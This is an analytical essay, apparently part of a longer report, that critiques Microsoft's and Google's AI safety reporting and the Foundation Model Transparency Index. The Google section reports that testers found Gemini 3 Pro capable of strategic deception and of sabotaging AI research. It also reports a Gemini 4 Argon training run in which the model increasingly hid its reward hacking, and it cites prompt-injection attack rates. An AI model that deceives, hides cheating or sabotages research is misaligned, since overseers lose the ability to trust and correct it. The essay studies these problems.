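Korman later updated his post to say that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year before. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* confirms that Bargury told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 8 August 2024 that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists Tamir Ishay Sharbat's demonstration, from that talk, of how to reach sensitive content "without leaving a trace".

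These short descriptions match the effect of Korman's flaw but don't show that the method was the same, so there may have been two related bugs. If there was only one, it went unfixed for at least a year after a public talk about it. heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, takes the one-bug view and adds that attackers had probably been using the trick since the conference. That is plausible, but heise offers no evidence for it.

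### Microsoft's version

Microsoft says in its 2026 report external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without the Unified Audit Log recording it. A separate internal logging system had captured the activity, and investigators used it to analyse more than 90 million security logs, assess the scope and identify customers who might be affected. They found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed exploitation. Microsoft says it fixed the problem.

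The paragraph contains no names, dates or severity rating, so only its description links it to Korman. The match is close, and the plural "researchers" could include Bargury too. The other candidate is a gap that Datadog, a monitoring company, found in Copilot Studio later in 2025, but it concerned administrators' changes to AI agents rather than access to files.

| Point | Microsoft, 2026 | Korman, 2025 | Can a reader check it? |
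|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot opened files without a proper record | Yes | Yes, with screenshots | No longer, but both sides agree |
| Who could cause it | "Attackers" | Any user, even by accident | No |
| Earlier warning | None mentioned; calls the issue "novel" | Bargury in 2024 | Partly, from public material on the talk |
| Severity and CVE number | Not mentioned | "Important", no number | Only the absence of a number |
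| Notice to customers | Not mentioned | Microsoft had no plans to give any | Only by asking customers |
| Internal investigation | More than 90 million logs | Not mentioned | No |
| Effect on customers | No evidence of harm | Logs probably wrong at any firm using Copilot | No |
| Fix | Complete | Promised for 17 August 2025 | Yes |

Korman has a commercial interest, since Pistachio sells security products and his post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The press coverage adds little independent support. heise largely follows his account, and *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database is based on his post alone. Microsoft's own paragraph is the best confirmation that the flaw existed, because the company had no reason to invent a defect in its product.

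Outsiders could also test the fix. On 22 August 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the file's details appeared in the log. But one successful test doesn't guarantee that a fix will last. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed the Copilot Studio gap by October 2025, but that logging for two of the four missing event types later became inconsistent again and was still unreliable in March 2026.

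### What "no evidence of customer harm" can mean

The figure of 90 million logs is a count of activity, and a reader can't tell what share of the relevant records it covers. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft first published its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026. If there were already 15 million in the summer of 2025, and each log covered one request, the investigators would have examined six requests per seat, about as many as a keen user makes in a morning. They may instead have first narrowed the search to requests with a missing file name, in which case 90 million would be an alarming total. Microsoft also doesn't give the period the logs cover, so it's unclear whether the search went back to Bargury's talk.

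A bigger problem is that Microsoft can't easily recognise harm of this kind. Its internal logs might show that a nurse asked Copilot to summarise a patient's file and had permission to open it, but only the hospital knows whether the nurse was treating that patient. Customers keep audit logs to make this judgement themselves, and they couldn't do so for entries they didn't know were missing.

Microsoft apparently had the missing information in its internal system, and it says it tried to identify the customers who might be affected. It doesn't say how many it found, or whether it told them or gave them the records. If it did either, that would answer most of Korman's complaint, and it would be odd not to mention it. A company that relied on the log to meet a legal duty might also count the gap itself as harm, even if nobody exploited it.

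### 11,000 submissions and 600 cases

On the facing page, Microsoft gives its incident figures for 2025. MSRC received more than 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them, about 5.5 percent, became full AI safety or security cases. The submissions may not all have been about AI, since MSRC also handles flaws in Windows and other Microsoft products, but the most common subjects, which included malicious use and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, suggest that they were. If they weren't, the 5.5 percent is a poor measure of the share of AI reports that had merit.

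A chart divides the cases into thirteen types. The largest are "not a vulnerability" (28 percent), "information disclosure" (21.3 percent) and "AI-derived harm" (13 percent). The text presents these as shares of the 600-odd cases, but no total from 600 to 699 would produce all the percentages in the chart. The smallest share, 0.1 percent, requires at least 667 cases, because one case out of any smaller total would round to 0.2 percent or more. The other percentages rule out every total from 667 to 699. Microsoft may have used a different total, or adjusted the figures so that they added up to 100.

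The choice of total makes a large difference. Thirteen percent of 600-odd cases is between 78 and 91, while 13 percent of 11,000 submissions is more than 1,400. An endnote warns that the data are "inherently noisy" and that readers should treat the results as "directional rather than precise measurements". The warning is fair, but giving percentages to one decimal place suggests more precision than that.

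If the chart does describe the escalated cases, about 40 percent of them were not confirmed as vulnerabilities or safety harms. 28 percent were not vulnerabilities, 7.4 percent were "not a safety harm", and in 4.5 percent the engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. The label "AI-derived harm" probably describes a type of case and doesn't mean that 13 percent of the cases hurt somebody, since most of the other labels, such as "spoofing" and "tampering", describe what a flaw would let someone do.

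The logging flaw shows that the number of cases is a poor measure of their importance. Security engineers call a flaw "repudiation" if it lets people deny what they did because no reliable record exists. That describes Korman's discovery well, and repudiation accounts for 0.1 percent of the cases, which would be a single case out of 600-odd. Microsoft may have put the flaw in another category, but it probably still added only one case to the total, the same as a flaw that affected nobody, even though it could have affected the logs of any company using Copilot.

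Reports also depend on people noticing a problem and writing in. Microsoft says that people ask its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, more than 50 million health questions a day. If one answer in a million were dangerous, that would be 50 dangerous answers a day and about 18,000 a year, some 200 times the 78 to 91 cases of "AI-derived harm". Hardly any recipients would report them to a security response centre, because many wouldn't know that the answer was wrong and the rest would be more likely to call a doctor.

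For the same reason, a change in the count is hard to interpret. If Microsoft receives 20,000 submissions next year, its products may have become less safe, more people may be using them, or more researchers may be looking for flaws. The count also depends on how easy it is to report a flaw, so a company with a simple reporting process will look worse on this measure than one whose form is hard to find.

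There is also no agreed definition of an incident, which matters more now that some laws require companies to report serious ones. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories, labels the logging flaw an "AI incident" while acknowledging that the coverage described no specific harm. The flaw would not count under a definition that required an injury or a loss.

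To estimate how often harm occurs, Microsoft would have to judge a random sample of conversations against a stated definition of harm. It already has much of the technology to do this. For a study of how people use Copilot, it removed identifying details from 37.5 million conversations and analysed them with software, so that no researcher read them. In a similar study of harmful answers, people would need to check some of the software's judgements, and the study would miss harm that appears only after the conversation ends.

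## Google's 2026 report: a summary that relies on other documents

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) came out in February and has 16 pages, compared with Microsoft's 69. Much of it is a guide to other Google documents, with links on nearly every page to research papers, product announcements and test results. On the *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, says that safety reports contain the full results for its most capable models and that model cards summarise them. A short report is a reasonable choice for general readers, provided that the links lead to the evidence.

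### Who approves a launch

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) followed NIST's four functions. The new report describes seven layers of governance instead, though the work is much the same. Google researches risks, writes policies, tests its systems, adds safeguards, reviews launches and monitors products after release. The seventh layer consists of the committees that make or inform the decisions.

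The Launch Review forum, a committee at Google DeepMind, approves model releases. Google is vaguer about applications, such as the Gemini chatbot app. Experts and several other forums review them, but Google doesn't say who can refuse a launch. In 2025 it was a little clearer, writing that executives assessed test results and safeguards before deciding whether to launch. Approval of applications matters because the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. A model that misreads a web page might give its user a bad summary, but in a browser that can shop, the same mistake could cost the user money.

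Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Council's members presumably have the power to stop a project, but Google says the Council's role is to give "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term risks and opportunities. Google doesn't give an example of a recommendation or say whether management has followed one.

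### The agent in Chrome

The case study on Chrome is the most concrete part of the report. Google has begun to let Gemini carry out tasks in the browser, which exposes Gemini to the same kind of hidden instructions that threaten Microsoft's Cowork.

Google describes four defences. A classifier checks every page for injected instructions. A second mechanism limits the agent to data related to its task, so an agent buying a train ticket shouldn't be able to reach the user's email. Another AI model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and vetoes any that don't match what the user wanted. The user also has to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments, social media posts and the use of credentials.

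This confirmation rule is easier to check than Microsoft's, because Google names specific actions and mentions no exception for permission given earlier. However, Google gives no figure for how often an attack gets past all four defences. It calls the Critic an "independent reviewer", but Google built both the Critic and the agent, so the Critic is independent only in the sense that the two are separate.

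Some of Google's test methods for agents were also unfinished. It had built a sandbox that imitates the web, where an agent can fail without hurting anyone. It was still introducing the "Buddy Agents" that watch an agent under test and developing tests of long interactions that involve personal data. The Chrome agent may have passed other tests, but by Google's own account, its system for testing agents lagged behind its products.

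### Four pages of benefits and one safety figure

Google devotes four of the report's 16 pages to the benefits of its AI and one to how it tests for harm. The benefits pages contain many results. Flood warnings helped more than 3,250 Nigerian households evacuate and secure their belongings in time, with a 90 percent drop in food insecurity, and an eye-screening system has supported nearly a million screenings. The figures don't always match. The foreword puts the number of people covered by flood forecasts at 700 million, while a later passage puts it at more than 2 billion, though the two numbers may measure different things.

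The 2026 report gives only one figure for safety testing. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make products generate harmful material, completed over 350 exercises "in 2025 alone". The 2025 report gave a figure of over 150 but didn't say what period it covered, so any growth rate is unreliable. If the 150 covered calendar year 2024, the number of exercises grew by a factor of about 2.3. If it was the team's total over two years, the average was 75 a year and the increase was nearly fivefold.

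Google's figure also doesn't show that it tests three and a half times as much as Microsoft, which reported more than 100 operations in 2025, because neither company defines its unit and Google's figure covers only the team that tests content. In 2025, Google described a separate AI Red Team for security attacks, but it has never said how many exercises that team runs.

The 2026 report also omits other figures from the 2025 report, including the 300 research papers on responsible AI and the 19,000 security professionals who had taken a risk self-assessment. The list of products certified under ISO 42001 is gone too. These were mostly activity counts, but without them readers have even less to compare from year to year.

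### Following "our most secure model yet" down the links

Google calls Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, its "most secure model yet" on the grounds that it went through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. That is a weak reason, since a model can be tested thoroughly and still do badly. Google also makes a stronger claim, that the evaluations showed less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), more resistance to prompt injection, and better protection against misuse for cyberattacks.

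Google links to two Google DeepMind documents that should contain the results, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

| Gain claimed in the progress report | In the model card | In the framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | Nothing | Nothing, though a related test found more manipulative language |
| More resistance to prompt injection | Nothing | A list of defences, without success rates |
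| Better protection against cyber misuse | Scores for the model's ability to attack | The same scores with the method, and a description of safeguards |

So neither document contains a number for any of the three gains. The numbers they do contain are about other things.

The model card compares Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five automated tests. In the three safety tests, a lower score appears to mean fewer violations of Google's policies. If so, text replies improved by 10.4 percentage points, while replies about images got worse by 3.1 points and replies in multiple languages by 0.2. Google's staff checked the flagged replies and found that nearly all the losses were false alarms or minor breaches. Google deserves credit for including the losses in the card, but its company-wide report mentions only gains.

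Like Microsoft with its Phi-3 models, Google DeepMind reports changes in scores but not the scores themselves, so the card doesn't show how common violations still are. Readers can't work out the scores from older cards either, because Google improved the tests and warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. The card describes human red teaming without giving any numbers. Gemini 3 Pro met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, but the card doesn't state them.

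The framework report explains the testing methods much better. It covers Google's Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. To see how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the critical level for cybersecurity, Google gave it 12 hard hacking challenges. It solved 11, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 harder challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

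Google DeepMind explains that it counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once in 75 attempts. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would solve a challenge about 53 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). This is a sensible way to look for danger, because an attacker can also keep trying. Google also discloses that the model took an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 challenges it solved, and that it had better tools than earlier models, so the rise from 6 to 11 isn't a strict comparison. Microsoft's 2026 report doesn't describe any test in this much detail.

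These scores measure how well Gemini 3 Pro can attack, but the claim was about protection. They show that the model would be more useful to a criminal if the safeguards failed. Google says its safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk but doesn't say how often they stop a request for help with an attack.

The framework report includes no test of sycophancy, but it does include one of manipulation, a related problem. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help somebody reach a decision. Google also ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read cards with common arguments. Both models changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor. The progress report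 omits these results, which are reassuring about severe harm but less so about everyday conversation.

### What the outside testers found

In the progress report, Google names three evaluators that assessed Gemini 3: Vaultis, Dreadnode and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Google also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Google says this outside scrutiny "validates" that its models follow the practices in its safety framework.

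The framework report contains findings from outside testers but identifies them only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell who ran each test, or even whether it was one organisation or several. Google wrote the summaries of their findings and does not link to any reports by the four organisations. The testers examined an earlier version of the model, which Google says was similar in capability to the final one.

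Some of the findings are less favourable than the word "validates" suggests. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. They also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at avoiding detection. That may well be right, but outsiders could assess it more easily if Google had described the circumstances or reported how often the deception occurred.

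In another test, outsiders sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Google reports that the rate of overtly harmful replies was "low". With a sample that large, the testers must have a fairly precise figure.

Of the figures missing from Google's report, the success rate of prompt-injection attacks is the easiest for outsiders to supply. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published these rates for many companies' models in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 2.3 percent of attacks succeeding, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The worst model, from Nvidia, had a rate of 94.3 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. The result doesn't confirm the claim about Gemini 3, an older model, but it suggests that Google had little reason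 to avoid publishing a figure. Google did worse in another Gray Swan test, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of cases, the worst result among the closed models mentioned.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A report that relies on links is also limited by when the linked documents appear. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. The first model card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), followed about three weeks later, in April. Readers had to wait longer for the details. In the May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said its next technical report would come only after the 2.5 series was generally available.

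In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments that it, Microsoft and other companies had made in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. But the commitments include public reporting without setting a deadline in days, so Google could publish late and still claim to have complied. Saying that outsiders tested a model also doesn't show whether they did so before its release.

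Google's defence relies heavily on the label "experimental". That label makes sense for a prototype that a few developers try out, but an experimental model can give people the same dangerous answer as a finished one. A rule requiring safety documents by the first day of public access would be harder to get around.

Google has since published its safety documents sooner. The model card and framework report for Gemini 3 Pro are dated the same month as its release. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also has a card, but with much less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for its safety policies and evaluation approach, and the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes it for presenting the frontier safety tests only as a quick summary. The progress report, published that same month, does not mention the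 new model.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In February 2025, the month it published its previous progress report, Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped a list of applications it would not pursue. The list had been in the 2018 version and included weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The 2025 report refers several times to the "updated AI Principles". In the foreword, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, writes that they centre on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative partnership, and reflect what the company is learning. The report doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. A reader who didn't already know about the old pledge would think Google had only updated the wording.

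Dropping the pledge not to build weapons was probably the most important change to Google's AI rules that year, and a report on how a company governs AI is the obvious place to explain it. Google was free to change its mind, and there are serious arguments for letting technology companies work with the armed forces of democratic countries. But the change also made Google harder to hold to account. A pledge not to build weapons is specific enough that outsiders could show Google had broken it. The 2025 report describes the core of the new principles as pursuing AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks, and Google itself judges whether they do.

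Both progress reports link to the web page with the principles, which makes an omission like this harder to notice because the page shows the current text. A reader would need an old copy to find out what was removed. The 2026 report mentions the update in one clause, again with no description of what changed.

### Gemini 4 Argon: an error with figures

Google's documents on single models have meanwhile become far more detailed. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to trusted cybersecurity partners (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*). Thirteen days later, Dragan and Popa (2026) published a post on its safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) has 217 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for several of the main risks.

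One passage describes a training run for Argon, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In this run, a penalty for such cheating accidentally affected the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. Among the cases in which the model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

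If the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in actual cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the increase in unmentioned cheating.

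This disclosure is far better than anything in the progress report. It includes a starting rate, a final rate and a comparison, and other developers can use it to avoid the same mistake. Google risked fairly little by making it, since the run was small and played no part in any released product. An equally frank account of a failure in a product would be a greater risk for the company.

Length hasn't fixed the older problems, either. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi read the report closely and found many scores impossible to interpret. He also accuses Google of switching its comparison between two older models so that Argon always wins, most clearly on sycophancy. Sycophancy is one of the areas where Google had claimed a gain for Gemini 3 without giving a figure.

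### Google's claims and the four questions

| Claim | Precise enough to be false? | Evidence public? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Independent confirmation from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 350 content red-team exercises in 2025 | Yes, once Google defines "exercise" | No | No | None reported |
| Gemini 3 is Google's "most secure model yet" | No: no measure of security | Partly, but mostly on other points | Partly, with new attacks | Partly: outside tests, summarised by Google |
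| Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges | Yes | Partly: method and score, not the challenges | No | Partly: Google says outside tests agreed |
| The Chrome agent asks before it makes a payment | Yes | No | Yes, any user with access can try | None reported |
| Silent cheating rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent in one training run | Yes | Partly: the figures, not the data | Only a similar run on another model | None reported |
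| The eye-screening system detects diabetic eye disease accurately | Yes, given a stated error rate | Yes, in a medical journal | Partly, with access to the system | Partly: regulators cleared its clinical use |

The eye-screening system, which appears in the pages about benefits, is the best supported example. A medical journal published a study of its accuracy in 2016. Google then worked with doctors to check it against existing cases, ran a large study on new patients in India and Thailand, and obtained the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in Europe. Local partners got clearance from regulators before using it in clinics. Gemini also answers health questions, but the progress report describes no comparable study of its answers.

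## Scoring companies on what they disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Readers can hardly compare Microsoft's report with Google's, because each company chooses which figures to report. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to solve this by asking every company the same questions. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer from 0 to 100 on what it discloses about its main foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks.

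The third edition came out on 9 December 2025, when Stanford HAI published the researchers' announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October 2026, treats it as current.

### How the researchers award points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the company released it. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens once people are using the model.

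The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven agreed to write a report on their own model, and the team compiled reports from public documents on six others it considered too important to leave out. An AI agent searched for information on those six in parallel. On average, it found information the team didn't have for 13 indicators per company and missed information for 8. The team still had to discard results that only looked relevant.

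The other ten companies got no score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part. One company, which the researchers don't name, argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell mainly to other businesses, though the three highest scorers also sell mainly to other businesses.

Two researchers independently judged every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could object or disclose more. They clarified or corrected about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. This last stage accounts for almost a quarter of the final average, so a company that ignored the researchers' emails probably scored lower than it would have if it had replied.

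### One question and three answers

One upstream indicator is whether the developer discloses the amount and type of the main hardware it used to build the model. In 2024 Meta answered "16000 NVIDIA A100s", which covers both. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta named the type of chip, Nvidia's H100, and said training took 7.38 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). It didn't say how many chips it used, and the total would fit about 10,000 chips running for a month or 30,000 running for ten days.

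Wan and colleagues list this among the cases where a company now discloses less. Meta got only two of the nine points for computing. Both seem to be for disclosing its compute provider and carbon emissions, so it evidently got none for hardware.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also became vaguer about its chips. In 2024 it reported 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's TPUs. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60 percent of them from Nvidia, without separating the two Nvidia models it had used. This still earned the point, because the researchers are strict about whether a company gives each item they ask for but fairly relaxed about precision. They also take the answer on trust, since they can't count the chips.

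### The scores

The last column of this table adds up the index's five indicators on risks and its five on safeguards, which the researchers call mitigations.

| Company | Who wrote the report | Score | Change since 2024 | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 6 |
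| Anthropic | Researchers | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | Company | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Researchers | 32 | New | 2 |
| Meta | Company | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Researchers | 26 | New | 0 |
| Mistral | Researchers | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Researchers | 14 | New | 0 |
| xAI | Researchers | 14 | New | 0 |

The mean score is 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. In one passage the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the mean of 40.69.

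IBM has the highest score in the index's history. It got all 34 upstream points and made six disclosures that no other company made, including the sources of its licensed training data and code that lets outsiders train the model themselves. It also put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later refinements. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to give a cost.

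IBM probably loses less by being open than OpenAI would. Granite is a small model, and IBM sells it to businesses partly on the promise that they can trust what went into it. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models that probably took the most computing power to train.

### How much did transparency really fall?

Most of the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from a change in the list of companies. The four newcomers average 21.5, and the published averages imply that the five companies no longer on the list averaged more than 60 in 2024. Among the nine companies that the team scored in both years, the mean fell by only five or six points.

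Even that smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Only 9 of the 100 are the same as in 2024. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the same information as in 2024 could therefore have lost points.

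The team has also changed how it gathers information, which affects the earlier rise too. In 2023 the researchers relied on what was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the jump from 37 to 58. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 all wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. Mistral's main model had also changed, from one that anyone could download to one that the company doesn't release for download. That was a real loss of openness, but it makes Mistral's 37-point fall a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

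Individual cases are better evidence than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and caused between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. The emissions range was too wide to be of much use, but the other two figures were useful. In 2025 the company gave none of these figures for its new model and referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta published no technical report on Llama 4. These examples suggest that transparency did decline, though probably by much less than 17 points.

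### Many tests, few ways to check them

The results on safety are the most useful part of the index for anyone who wants to verify companies' claims.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat them | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with those tests | 0 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
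| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat them | 1 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| A list of the model's safeguards | 8 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes test results that show what its model can do, but far fewer publish results on risk. Wan and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since good results help sell the model, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company. A company earns the point for risk tests only if it publishes the results when it releases the model. The four that did were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google's absence fits with its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

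Overlap between training and test data matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data with their answers. A model that remembers all 300 and gets 60 percent of the new questions right will score 72 percent (300 + 420 out of 1,000). The indicator covers only tests of ability, but the same problem could affect safety tests. A model might learn to refuse the harmful requests in a well-known test but still answer similar ones it hasn't seen. No company adequately discloses the overlap, so readers can't correct for it.

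Outsiders' access varies by company. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI named the parties they hired to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Five companies said they give outside researchers free use of their models, but only Amazon and IBM disclosed roughly how many outsiders have special access. Even a full list of testers would leave out the most important information: what they found and whether the company let them publish it.

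IBM is the only company whose risk tests an outsider could repeat. Its report scores the model from 0 to 1 on each of seven kinds of harm, with higher being better. For example, the model got 0.87 on deception and 0.81 on leaking personal information. But the scores are labeled Granite 3.0, while the index assessed Granite 3.3, and IBM doesn't explain in the disclosure whether 0.81 is good enough for a bank that handles customer records.

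### What a point is worth

A company earns a point for disclosing information, whether or not the information is true. For example, IBM reported that its model cost $10 million. The researchers confirmed that IBM gave a figure and broke it down, but nobody checked the figure against IBM's accounts. A company that carefully invented its answers could in principle match IBM's score of 95.

A company can earn a point for information it doesn't have if it says the data would have to come from another firm and names that firm. This rule is fair to companies that rent their computers or sell through partners. But it means that Writer could get full marks for usage data in a year when, as Wan and colleagues report, no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

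Every indicator also counts equally, so publishing the terms of use earns as many points as publishing risk test results. A company could disclose nothing about risks or safeguards and still score 90. Writer's total is more than double OpenAI's, but OpenAI got 7 of the 10 points for risks and safeguards and Writer got 4. The separate indicators are more useful than the total to a reader who mainly cares about safety.

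Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and those that left it to the researchers average 25. Part of the gap exists because a company can disclose things that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. But secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. To separate these effects, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on information anyone can find, such as a public change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these, compared with 3.5 for the others, so they probably are more open, but by less than the total scores suggest.

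The researchers disclose their ties to the industry. One of the lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and the Stanford centres that house the project have partnerships with Google and IBM. Anyone who thinks IBM was scored too generously can score it again, because the team published the companies' reports and the criteria for every indicator. The ties would be a serious concern if the scoring were secret. The index therefore does well on the first three of the four questions: its scores are precise, the evidence for them is public, and outsiders can repeat the work. The researchers couldn't answer the fourth for any company, because they had no inside access.

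### Why the large developers end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all score between 31 and 46 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety organisation. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

This explanation fits Google well, since its score has barely moved in three years (40, 47 and 41), but it fits Meta badly. Meta lost 29 points in a year when it wrote its own report and saw its score before publication, so it can't have been very worried about its ranking.

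The researchers also observe that large companies can afford staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn downstream points, but are more guarded about how they build their models. Google told the team that publishing its training compute could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Copyright lawsuits are another reason not to disclose training data. This simpler explanation may be enough to account for large companies scoring near the middle, even if none of them cared about the ranking.

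### Whether a ranking changes anything

The best evidence that the index puts useful pressure on companies is that some disclosed information because of it. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and companies set up internal procedures in 2024 to answer the researchers' questions. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. Now 8 of the 13 companies in the index disclose how they do this, partly because some made new disclosures for the index. Wan and colleagues write that the EU drew on the first edition for the transparency rules in its AI Act.

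But companies can stop taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, but only 30 percent of those contacted in 2025 did. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. A company may also learn to answer the questions without becoming more open in general. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' examples, which makes them easier to compare but also shows how closely a company can tailor its answers to the index.

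The index seems to work on companies that already have a reason to be open, such as those whose business customers ask similar questions, but it has done little to change companies that believe they benefit from secrecy. Scoring every important developer, whether or not it cooperates, would give Microsoft a score and at least remove the advantage of declining to take part. The AI agent could make that cheaper.

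### Grading conduct instead of disclosure

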